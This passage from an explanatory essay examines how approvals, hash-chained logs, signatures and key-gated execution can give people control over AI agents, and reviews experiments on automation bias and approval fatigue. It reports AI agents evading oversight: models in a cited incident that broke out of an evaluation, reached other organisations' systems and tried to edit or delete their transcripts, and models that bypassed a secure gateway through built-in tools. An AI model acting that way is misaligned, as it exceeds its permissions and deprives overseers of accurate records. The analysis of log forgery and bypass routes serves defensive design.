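A simpler approach keeps the approval inside one application. Microsoft (2026) describes a sample assistant that can't open an IT incident directly. It records a pending action and returns a preview, and a separate part of the application runs the action only after the same signed-in person confirms it. (The incident system in the demonstration was a mock-up.) The stored action connects the preview to the result, so the approval is tied to what was previewed as long as nothing can edit the stored action in between. This may be enough for a company's internal use, but an outsider would have to trust the company's records to learn what the person saw and confirmed.

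Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* deals with an earlier step, deciding which actions need approval. Before an agent uses a tool, a policy can return the verdict "escalate". The host, the program running the agent, must then send the action to an approval system, or block it if there is none. According to Microsoft, the host also supplies the approval status for each later check. The host is therefore responsible for ensuring that an approval for a €640 payment isn't used for a €6,400 request.

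Errico's AARM is an open specification for systems that intercept an agent's actions before they run. When an action needs approval, the system must block it until a person decides, give that person the full context, and apply a time limit. For every action, the system must also produce a signed receipt containing the tool, its parameters and the decision. Where relevant, the receipt also contains the approver's identity, the approver's decision and the time.

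Anyone with the system's public key can check an AARM receipt offline, so nobody can change the €640 on it unnoticed. But the system signs the receipt, and the approver is only a name in one of its fields. If the system recorded the wrong person or an approval that nobody gave, the receipt would still pass the check. This makes it weaker evidence than a signature from the approver's own key. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), another draft, requires that a named approver sign the exact action with a key only she holds and that the approval work only once.

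Ganesan proposes something similar for agents that write and publish software. A separate program, which the agent can't control, holds the agent's keys in secure hardware. For a high-risk action, such as publishing a software package, this program sends a summary to the approver's phone. She uses her passkey to sign a hash that covers the action, the service that will carry it out, a one-time challenge from that service and a counter. The service checks her signature before it grants access. Because this check happens outside the organisation that runs the agent, a mistake in that organisation's software wouldn't by itself let an unapproved package through. Ganesan has not built a full version, and the approver still has to trust the software that writes and displays the summary.

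| Design | What ties the approval to the action | Who approves or signs | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, with the user present | Both mandates contain the hash of the shop's checkout | The user's key or the agent provider's key signs | The shop checks the purchase; the card company and payment processor check the payment |
| Microsoft's sample assistant | A stored pending action | A signed-in user confirms | The operator |
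| AARM receipt | One signed record holds both the action and the approval | The AARM system signs | Anyone with the receipt and the system's public key |
| Agent Authenticator | The approver signs a hash that covers the action | The approver's passkey signs | The service that receives the request |

No commercial product appears to implement the last of these designs yet. Ganesan knows of none that ties an agent's key both to verified secure hardware and to a mandate signed with a person's passkey.

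### Approving limits in advance

So far, the reviewer has approved each action separately. Errico notes that agents can take hundreds of actions a minute. At 200 actions a minute and ten seconds per review, an organisation would need more than 33 people reviewing without a break to keep up with one agent, and the reviewers would soon tire of it.

The alternative is to approve limits beforehand and let the agent act freely within them. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for a research leader. If she approves every reply, she delegates almost nothing, but if she only reviews patterns afterwards, she may notice a breach of confidentiality too late. They argue that she should instead set rules, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, then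 inspect the results and refine the rules. They regard this as an addition to case-by-case intervention, because the escalation conditions determine when the agent must consult her.

Cryptography can make some of these limits binding. Version 0.2 of Google's protocol added payments without a human present, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. The user signs "open" mandates, which can restrict the shops, items, price range, total budget and how often the agent may buy. They also include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs the final mandates. The shop and the card company then check that the purchase meets the user's limits.

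In the documentation's example, an open mandate permits one pair of limited-edition trainers from one shop and expires after an hour. The agent signs for a $199 purchase 19 seconds later. An approval this narrow leaves the agent little to decide. In another AP2 example, a user wants two concert tickets for at most $1,000, close to the main stage. The price limit is easy to check, but someone has to translate "close" into particular seats. Because the agent drafts the mandate, the user needs to check the agent's translation before she signs. If the shop is unsure whether it can meet her request, it can refuse to proceed until she confirms.

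An open mandate also needs protection against reuse. AP2 forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, so that it can't approve several purchases with the same mandate. But the rule works only if the agent obeys it, so to be safe, a card company should keep its own record of the mandates it has already honoured.

A person who signs a mandate never sees the individual acts it allows. Suppose the reviewer in the benefits office signs one for rent payments of up to €700 each to 30 registered landlords, with a total of €20,000 a month. The agent can't pay an unknown account or exceed the total, so the possible loss is limited to €20,000 a month. But it can still pay the wrong landlord on the list, or pay Mr Brandt €700 when the rent is €640, and every such payment will pass the check.

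Some harms also arise only when permitted actions are combined. Errico's example is an agent that is allowed to read confidential files and send email, and leaks information by doing one after the other. A mandate that lists the two permissions separately would allow this. To prevent it, the enforcement point has to take the agent's earlier actions into account, and the person who sets the limits has to think of the combination. Baum and colleagues themselves discuss the risk that approval in advance creates an illusion of control.

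The objection is decisive where the law requires a person to decide each case. A reviewer who signs "refuse every claim without a payslip" has made a rule, and the software then applies it to claimants she has never considered. Under the GDPR, those refusals would probably still count as solely automated. A Californian insurer couldn't use such a rule to deny treatment either, because a clinician must consider each patient's history.

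Elsewhere, the choice depends mainly on how much harm an agent could do within the limits and whether anyone could undo it. The benefits office might reasonably approve routine rents in advance but require a separate signature for a new account or an unusual amount. Ganesan's design allows both, because the signed mandate lists the actions that need fresh approval. Every request carries one flag for whether the action is within the mandate and another for whether a person approved that specific action. A service or an auditor can therefore tell whether someone approved the €640 payment itself or only the limits that allowed it.

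## Does a cryptographic record give a person control?

Flags like those in Ganesan's design let an auditor check afterwards whether a person approved a payment. Operators of AI systems often promise more. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims that operators commonly make. An intact log can show that nobody was in control, although someone who hears this claim may well conclude that people are.

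### A chain of three entries

Suppose the benefits office's log for claim 882 has three entries:

- *r*(1), at 10:02: the model proposes refusing the claim
- *r*(2), at 10:20: Ms Weber, the reviewer, rejects the refusal
- *r*(3), at 18:00: the software sends the refusal letter

Ms Weber said no, but the letter went out anyway, so her override was only advisory. This would look bad in court. An administrator at the office can also edit the log.

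A hash chain helps to expose such an edit. Next to each entry, the software stores a hash that it computes from the entry and the previous hash:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), *r*(*i*))

Here *H* is the hash function, *r*(*i*) is entry number *i*, and *h*(0) is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every entry up to that point. Real hashes are often 64 characters long, but this example uses four made-up characters to show what happens when the administrator changes "rejects" to "confirms" in entry 2.

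| Entry | Hash before the change | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| *r*(1) | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| *r*(2) | a94b | 5f20 |
| *r*(3) | 03d8 | e617 |

If he edits only the text, anyone who recomputes the second hash gets 5f20 and sees that the log still contains a94b. If he also replaces a94b with 5f20, the second entry passes the check but the third fails, because the software computed 03d8 from a94b. So he replaces 03d8 with e617 as well. No later entry depends on that hash, so the whole chain now passes.

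A longer chain would only have taken him a little more computing time, since a laptop can recompute a million hashes in seconds. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway for AI agents that keeps a hash chain of its decisions. The paper acknowledges that if someone with enough access rewrites the entire database, others can detect it only if they hold the chain's latest hash somewhere else.

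### Lodging a hash with an outsider

The office can solve this problem by recording the hash 03d8 somewhere it doesn't control, such as with an auditor, with a timestamping service or on a public blockchain. This requires sharing only the hash, so the claimant's file stays private. When her lawyer later recomputes the chain and gets e617, the mismatch proves that someone changed the log. The protection depends on that outside copy because a hash chain without a secret key is only as strong as the earlier value that the person relying on it has kept (Kumaresan, 2026, *counter-sign*).

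The time of lodging also matters. If the office lodges the hash at midnight, the administrator can rewrite the day's entries until then, or even add a confirmation at 23:00 and date it 10:20. Brömme (2026) notes in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that a lodged hash proves only that a record existed by the time of lodging, not when someone created it. To prove that a confirmation came before a letter, the office has to lodge the confirmation before it sends the letter.

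A dishonest office could also give 03d8 to its auditor and e617 to the court, and each would then hold a value that matches a complete, consistent log. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) therefore recommends that independent witnesses sign the values they receive or compare them with one another.

Some systems instead mix a secret key into each hash, so that an intruder without the key can't rebuild the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain of this kind by changing, deleting, reordering and forging entries. The check caught all 500 alterations. But the simulated attacker didn't have the key, whereas the benefits office would have the key to its own chain. Ganesan reduces this risk by keeping a separate key for evidence in secure hardware and regularly replacing it so that someone who steals the current key can't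 use it to forge earlier entries.

Records may also need protection from the AI agents they describe. Brömme cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of an internal security evaluation and gained access to other organisations' systems. Investigators found that some agents had tried to edit or delete the transcripts of their actions. An outside hash would have exposed changes to anything the software had already recorded and lodged but, as Brömme acknowledges, would not have prevented the agents' conduct.

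### What an intact chain proves

If the office lodges its hashes promptly and each reviewer signs her own entries, the chain can settle only some disputes about claim 882.

| Statement | Does the chain prove it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody has changed, removed or reordered entries since the office lodged the hash | Yes |
| The rejection comes before the letter in the log | Yes, although the log's order can differ from the order of events |
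| Someone used Ms Weber's key to sign the rejection | Yes |
| The log contains every refusal the office sent | No |
| The entries are true | No |
| A reviewer who signed a confirmation understood the case and could have refused | No |

Cryptographic records can omit events regardless of which product creates them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system of this type and states that the system guarantees the integrity of recorded events but not that all events reach the recorder. Zhao proves that no amount of hashing or signing can ensure that every event is recorded.

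The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, the office sends two refusals in March, and a reviewer has confirmed both. In the second, it also sends a third that nobody confirmed, and leaves it out of the log. The entries, hashes, signatures and lodged values are identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only these records must reach the same verdict in both. If she finds that a reviewer confirmed every refusal, she is wrong about the second history, and if she finds the opposite, she is wrong about the first. She can therefore conclude only that the records don't settle the matter.

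With the same records, a single refusal that has no matching confirmation is still enough to prove a violation, provided that someone independent keeps a complete list of the confirmations. To support the office's claim about all its refusals, the auditor needs a source that would reveal any refusal missing from the log, such as the postal company's own list of letters. She can then look for letters without a log entry, which reveal omissions, and entries without a letter, which suggest false records.

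Comparing an agent's log with an outside record may reveal a mismatch without showing its cause. Zhao gives a hypothetical example in which an agent's signed log passes every check and contains three emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside its logged route, or a person may have used the same account.

A hash chain can also preserve a false record. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, studied the programs that run AI coding agents and record what the agents do. They gave one of these programs a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

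Records can be wrong without any such interference. In one set of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used program, produced 19 records that omitted some of the model's attempted actions. It had refused to carry out a reply from the model, then saved neither the reply nor the refusal, and each record still looked complete.

An auditor also cannot rely on careful reading to detect alterations. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked people and AI models whether someone had altered them. By majority vote, the human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones. The model that best distinguished the two flagged 49% and 5%. Comparing the records with a separate ledger of the messages between the model and the program worked much better. In a later test, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

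A ledger doesn't record what a reviewer understood. She may have misread the case before she signed, or her manager may have told her to confirm everything. Kumaresan's protocol also produces a signed receipt when nobody responds, so an auditor can see that the deadline passed and a default applied. If the default is "reject", the action doesn't run. If it were "approve", the action would run without any person's approval, and the receipt would be just as authentic.

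### Was a human able to intervene?

An auditor may know that a log is authentic and still be unable to answer a legal question from it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026), a technical report from July, gives a criterion for when such a question can be answered from a record. The criterion covers yes-or-no questions about specific events, such as whether protected data left an organisation, but not broader qualities such as fairness.

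Janssen gives these questions a common form: did an event of type *X*, in legal category *C*, stand in relation *R* to an event of type *Y*? A record answers the question if some procedure that reads only the record always gets the right result. According to Janssen, this is possible only if the record contains two things, explicitly or in an equivalent form:

- a typing, which assigns the recorded events to the legal category
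- the relation on which the answer depends, such as where information came from, who had authority, or whether that authority was valid at the time

Suppose a log shows that an agent read a file and later sent an email. Without typing, an investigator can't tell whether the file contained protected data or whether the email left the organisation. With typing but no relation, she can tell both, but not whether the email contained anything from the file. Janssen therefore regards both typing and the relation as necessary. They aren't sufficient, because a well-structured record can still be incomplete or false.

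One of Janssen's example questions is "Was a human able to intervene?" The answer depends on whether a person had the authority to intervene and enough time to do so. An ordinary log shows what the software did, but not whether anyone could have stopped it. To show that, it would need to record at least the state of the person's authority and the time they had to intervene relative to the decision.

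In the version of the benefits system where a reviewer has 48 hours to stop a refusal, the difference might look like this:

| Time | Ordinary log | Record that meets Janssen's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | Item 914 created | A proposed refusal of a benefit, which has legal effect, appears on Ms Weber's screen |
| Monday to Wednesday | Nothing | Ms Weber is on duty, may stop refusals without a manager's consent, and has a stop command available |
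| Wednesday, 10:00 | Letter 914 sent | The refusal takes effect, and no stop command has arrived |

The ordinary log would look the same if Ms Weber had been on holiday that week. The fuller record would show her absence if its entries were accurate. It would also need to show her workload, because a 48-hour period is little use if the office can read only 300 of the 400 refusals it receives each day.

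Janssen concludes from this that a bare log might satisfy part of the AI Act's duty to record events and still be no evidence that effective oversight was possible. Janssen argues that a record can't support a finding if it lacks the facts on which that finding depends, but doesn't claim that the Act prescribes a particular data format.

Put this way, the criterion seems close to a truism. If an answer depends on a fact, a record without that fact can't supply the answer. Janssen acknowledges that the criterion would be trivial if the records in use already contained the typing and the relations. It is useful in practice because it requires an investigator to write down what would settle a question before she looks at the log. If the office had done this, it would have noticed that its log didn't record who was on duty.

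Janssen plans to test the criterion by asking three panels of experts, in fields such as audit and data protection, the same questions about the same cases. One panel will see only an action log, another will also see how the events relate to one another, and a third will see both the relations and the legal types. The experts may answer "yes", "no" or "cannot determine". If the panel with the bare log answers relational questions as well as the panel with the full record, the criterion is either false or trivial. As of July 2026, Janssen had fixed the design but hadn't recruited anyone, and no results appear to have come out by early December.

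### What would have happened otherwise

Even in the fuller record, the statement that Ms Weber had a stop command available is a claim about what would have happened if she had used it, rather than a report of an event.

Suppose the office has two versions of its software. Clicking "stop" cancels the letter in version A but does nothing in version B, where a faulty update has disconnected the button. Ms Weber agrees with a refusal and doesn't click. Both versions then write the same entries at the same times, and both chains pass the check. She could have stopped the letter only in version A, but an investigator can't tell from the log of that case which version was running or whether its button worked. Zhao's proof about omitted refusals has the same structure, in that two different situations produce the same records.

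The claim can be stated more exactly. Let *T* be the set of all runs that the system could produce, *t* the run that took place and *m* a moment before the letter went out. Ms Weber was able to stop the letter at *m* if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- *T* contains at least one run that is identical to *t* up to *m* and in which she then clicks "stop" before the deadline
- in every such run, the letter does not go out

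The first condition fails if she is absent or has no access to the button, and the second fails if the button doesn't work every time. A log describes *t*, but both conditions concern other runs. Computer scientists call a condition on a single run a trace property and a condition on a set of runs a hyperproperty. Janssen uses the distinction mainly for barriers meant to stop confidential information from reaching another department, but it also applies here. Baum and Laux's causal definitions also refer to possible runs, so a log of one run can't establish that someone was "on the loop" in their sense.

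The log does become informative when someone intervenes. If Ms Weber clicks "stop" and no letter goes out, she was able to stop that letter. If the letter goes out anyway, as in claim 882, she was not able to stop it with that command. An investigator can apply such a result to other cases only if she knows that the relevant conditions were the same, including which version of the software ran in each case and what its code does. Janssen similarly notes that monitoring can go beyond a single run if the monitor has knowledge of the system.

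Tamper-evident records have a more modest use in judging whether an override worked. The office could lodge a hash of its software each time it installs an update. If Ms Weber later stops a letter, an investigator can check whether the same version was running during a disputed case a week earlier. If it was, that suggests the override would have worked then too. This evidence is strong if the stop command depends only on a few lines of code on one machine, and weaker if it also depends on a network connection or a colleague who answers the phone.

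### Withholding the key

A different approach is key-gated execution, in which an output has no effect until a person releases it with a key or signature she controls. This design can give her control even if nobody keeps a log.

The best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s, the United States had nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe, and the soldiers with physical access to them were not the people entitled to decide on their use. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy decided to obtain these locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces.

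The computer scientist Steven Bellovin describes the device as a cryptographic combination lock. According to Bellovin (2004), it should stop enemy countries, terrorists and rogue or pressured American troops, but the original concern was America's allies. Little is public about how the locks work, so outsiders have to rely partly on their reputation for being hard to bypass.

A soldier alone with a locked weapon can't arm it without the combination. A perfect log of who had armed the weapon would be a poor substitute for the lock, because the weapon might have gone off before anyone read the log.

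The same idea works for payments if the bank enforces it. Suppose the benefits office's bank pays Mr Brandt only when it receives an instruction for that exact payment with Ms Weber's signature. The bank still won't pay if the AI agent proposes the payment repeatedly or writes in the office's database that she has approved it. She would keep control over that payment even if every line in the office's own log were wrong.

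*A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, an unsigned post on an EU discussion platform, contrasts this approach with ordinary policy software, which may return "deny" but can't stop the requesting program from ignoring the answer. If the control system holds a decryption or signing key that the output needs, ignoring a denial achieves nothing. The post's wording closely matches Das's proposal, so the post probably isn't independent support for the idea.

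### Two proposals for AI agents

*Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) and a draft by Schrock both apply this principle to AI agents. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF and that have no official standing. Das is an independent inventor with pending patent applications on parts of the design, and Schrock's draft comes from a company that develops the protocol.

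In Das's design, every action an agent proposes begins as a "candidate act" with no effect. A protected component checks the act against the rules that apply to it, stores evidence of the check and issues an authorisation for that act alone. A separate component where the act would take effect, such as in a payment system, then confirms that the act hasn't changed, that nobody has revoked the permission and that the authorisation hasn't been used. Whoever presents the authorisation must also prove they hold a separate key, so a stolen copy isn't enough. The design is fail-closed, meaning that the act is blocked if a check fails or can't be completed.

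Das has published working code that passes all 58 of its tests, which include changing a refund's destination after authorisation and trying to use the same authorisation twice. The tests show that the sample program follows its own rules when it runs with test keys, but not that a bank or hospital could connect all its routes to the program.

A more basic difficulty for human control is that Das's design doesn't always require a person's approval. The protected component can check for it, alongside spending limits and the agent's identity. If an organisation leaves that condition out, the design releases an output only if it meets the organisation's policy. That may be useful, but Ms Weber would have no say in a particular payment.

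Schrock's EP receipts do require a named person to sign the exact action. Schrock calls such a receipt "evidence, not authorization" and distinguishes three ways to use it:

- Under strong enforcement, the system that carries out the action, such as the payment system, checks the approval itself and refuses to act without it.
- Under standard enforcement, a separate program between the agent and that system makes the check, and an operator who controls the program's code can bypass it.
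- Under evidence-only use, the action runs regardless and the receipt serves only for audit.

Ms Weber could produce the same valid signature under all three arrangements. The payment would require her signature under strong enforcement but wouldn't be affected by it under evidence-only use. An outsider who sees only the signature can't tell which arrangement the office has. Schrock therefore requires each receipt to state the arrangement, though the sample software didn't yet do this as of the draft's August 2026 version. Even when it does, the statement will come from the operator, so someone will still have to inspect the payment system to check it.

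### Can someone get around the key?

The argument that a key gives Ms Weber control rests on three assumptions, each of which can be false: that the effect can't happen without the key, that only she can use the key, and that she uses it only for effects she intends.

An agent may be able to carry out the same action without going through the gate. Kodathala tested two programs for running agents with their built-in tools left on alongside a secure gateway. The models used the built-in tools to carry out the sensitive action and never called the gateway. Das requires designers to close such alternatives, including direct commands, browsers and other plug-ins. As with the reference monitor, the gate can be bypassed by any route its designers did not think of.

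Software can cause some effects without a cryptographic key. A bank can insist on a signature because a transfer requires its cooperation, but a program that can delete a file may not need anyone's cooperation. Inaction is even harder to control with a key, because if benefits software never submits a claim for payment, the claimant gets nothing and no action that requires a key ever takes place.

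Administrators may also control the keys. Suppose Ms Weber loses her phone and an administrator registers a new key in her name. If he keeps that key himself, he can sign as Ms Weber without forging anything. Schrock therefore claims only that the design stops the company running the approval service from forging an approver's signature. The stronger claim, that the company can't obtain an unauthorised approval, holds only if someone else controls the list of registered keys.

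Kumaresan's protocol needed a similar correction, because a compromised coordinating service could forge receipts in the first version. The second version uses keys that the service doesn't hold, requires each one to be certified with a separate organisational key, and rejects the old receipts. This protects an organisation from a dishonest supplier. It does less for a benefits claimant who distrusts the organisation, because the agency would still decide which key belongs to Ms Weber. An outside body would need to confirm the registration.

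Secure hardware doesn't establish who is using the key either. Sambrook and Sovio (2026) point out in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* that a hardware device can keep a key from being copied and still sign any request that arrives in a valid session. The device has no information about what the person wanted. If Ms Weber unlocks her key in the morning and leaves it available to the agent all day, the agent can sign. A signature reflects her decision only if she approves each payment separately or fixes its exact content beforehand.

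The software that checks the signature may be replaceable too. If the check is part of the office's own payment program, an engineer can install a version without it. An override still binds the AI model if the model can't change the program. But a claimant who doesn't trust the office can't be sure that the check was in place when the office decided her case. She is better protected if the bank checks the signature, because the office can't change the bank's software. The office could then pay without the signature only if the bank cooperated or its check failed.

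Finally, the right person may use her own key to approve the wrong action. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The signatures on the transaction were valid, but the signers did not intend that transfer.

A key can't correct such a mistake, because checking a signature shows only that it matches the transaction. A trusted display reduces the risk. For high-value actions, Schrock also requires a second display that the company running the approval service doesn't control, so that a single faulty or dishonest source can't mislead the approver.

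### Lost keys and several signers

Requiring a key to stop unauthorised actions can also stop necessary ones. Military leaders worried that locks would make nuclear weapons less ready for use, and the government did not extend them to every weapon at once. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on installing them in Minuteman missiles until officials had considered a feasibility report.

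In the benefits office, the equivalent emergency is a tenant who faces eviction on a day when Ms Weber is ill. The office could give keys to several reviewers and require some number of them to sign. If *n* people hold keys and each is reachable with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least *k* of them are reachable is

*P*(*k*, *n*, *q*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *q*^*j* (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *j*), with the sum running from *j* = *k* to *n*,

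where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people out of *n*. The same formula gives the chance that a thief obtains enough keys, if *q* now stands for the chance of stealing each one. Suppose each reviewer is reachable 90% of the time and each key has a 1% chance of theft.

| Signatures required | Chance that too few reviewers are reachable | Chance that a thief obtains enough keys |
|---|---|---|
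| 1 of 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 of 2 | 19% | 0.01% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Requiring two out of three keys improves both figures compared with a single key. The office would still miss the deadline for about one in 36 urgent payments, which may be too many. It could keep a spare key in a safe, but anyone who can open the safe would then have the same power as a reviewer.

The calculation also assumes that the three reviewers fail independently. A single network failure could make them all unreachable, and all three could sign after reading the same misleading document, much as two checkers can confirm the same false biometric match.

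The office can avoid part of the problem by requiring a key to release an effect but not to stop one. If the key is lost, payments are delayed, but Ms Weber can still halt the agent. This works when a delay is safer than a mistake, which isn't the case for a medical system that must act continuously to keep a patient alive. A switch that lets a clinician intervene may be the better choice there.

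### When recording contributes to control

Records have an advantage over keys, since a lost log entry doesn't stop an urgent payment. Detection may be enough when someone can undo the effect. If the office pays Mr Brandt twice and finds the mistake in the log next morning, it can probably recover the money, but finding a mistake that way doesn't help a tenant who has already lost her home. A reliable log may also deter a manager from ordering staff to ignore a rejection, because she knows that a court could find out. However, it deters people only if they expect someone to read it, and it doesn't prevent program faults.

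Recording can do more if a decision cannot take effect without it. Das requires evidence of a check to exist before or when the authorisation is released. The benefits office and its bank could apply this rule with an outside log. The bank would pay only if an instruction came with Ms Weber's signed approval and a receipt showing that the log had accepted the approval. Every payment through the bank would then leave a record, which would also close the gap in Zhao's proof for those payments. But a failure of the log would stop them all.

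Web browsers already use a similar arrangement. A website proves its identity with a certificate, and major browsers reject most certificates that lack proof of submission to public logs. An authority that issues a false certificate can't simply keep it secret, because browsers wouldn't accept it. The owner of the real website can search the logs and find the false certificate. But the requirement only ensures that a certificate is recorded, not that it is legitimate or that a person consented to it, so a false certificate can still work until someone notices it.

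The same limit would apply in the benefits office if the software only had to write a log entry before sending each letter. On claim 882, Ms Weber's rejection was in the log more than seven hours before the letter went out, but sending the letter didn't depend on what the log contained.

A cryptographic record lets people detect a violation, but preventing one requires a gate. The record contributes to control if the action cannot happen without it, and it gives a person control if it must contain her decision. If the letter program had required Ms Weber's signed confirmation of the refusal, it would have found her rejection and sent nothing.

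## Do people use the power to override, and how can that be tested?

If the benefits office can't refuse a claim without Ms Weber's signed confirmation, she controls every refusal. This helps claimants only if she notices and rejects the wrong refusals. Several experiments have measured how well people in her position do this, and the results are mostly discouraging.

### Physicians and a failing AI

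Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system recommended an answer for each recording. The researchers told participants that the system was 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations by hand so that its accuracy fell over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

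Participants could overrule the AI on any recording, and their answer was binding. With the AI's recommendations, they classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. In the second and third blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than participants did without it.

The 58% accuracy in the last block is worse than it looks, because random guessing would have scored 50%. There were only two possible answers and the AI always gave the wrong one, so participants overruled it 58% of the time. After the experiment, six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said so.

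Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and many expect it to reduce automation bias. Here it made no difference overall, and in the last block the participants who answered first did worse than the others (52% against 65%).

A possible reason is that participants in this group lost confidence in their own first answers before they lost trust in the AI, even though those answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who kept disagreeing with a supposedly 96% accurate system began to doubt themselves. Having reviewers form an independent view first doesn't help if they then give it up.

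The experiment was small and tested one skill, without a patient or any other clinical information. Few real systems go from 90% accuracy to 0% within 40 cases. But a slower decline might be even harder to notice, and physicians in a clinic also face fatigue and time pressure.

### Wrong suggestions and biased ones

An AI that is only sometimes wrong can still mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each one, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

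| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A hospital would probably not keep a product that was wrong in 30% of cases, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

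In these two experiments each case had a correct answer. Bias is harder to catch, because a reviewer may see nothing wrong with any single recommendation. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied bias in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany, who each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a lending game, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

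About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, and that favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference, since participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided without AI tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI participants discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The Commission's own summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

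However, even when the AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the result to algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants overruled the fair AI partly to choose the kind of applicant they already preferred, so an override can bring the reviewer's own bias into a decision. They also followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences.

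In interviews afterwards, some of the professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and an employer could provide both the guidance and the feedback.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

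That number alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve them too. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. To find out whether people read the prompts, a tester has to include one that they should reject.

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would reject a dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

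In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) give several reasons for such results. The user must supervise the agent while doing her own work. To judge a single command, she may need to know the agent's plan, its earlier steps and the files it has changed, and the agent produces all this faster than she can read it. They also argue that long use of automation weakens the skills that supervision requires. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation", because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

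Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for several groups of customers. In this mode, a separate program called a classifier checks each action and blocks those it labels dangerous. In the study, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught six that it missed, and 110 got past both. Anthropic was testing its own product and doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands.

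This is awkward for anyone who relies on human approval for safety, because a program was the better check. Under auto mode, most actions take effect without a person's decision. Claude Code returns to manual approval mainly when the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. An organisation that only wants to prevent damage may reasonably prefer this arrangement, but it doesn't help the benefits office, which has promised that a person decides every refusal. The office could still use a classifier to mark doubtful refusals so that Ms Weber spends more time on them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

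### When an override makes results worse

In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI alone was right 90% of the time, but participants who could overrule it were right only 81% of the time. They must have overruled between nearly a tenth of its correct answers, if they never caught its single error, and about a fifth, if they always caught it. In the hiring and lending experiment, too, most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

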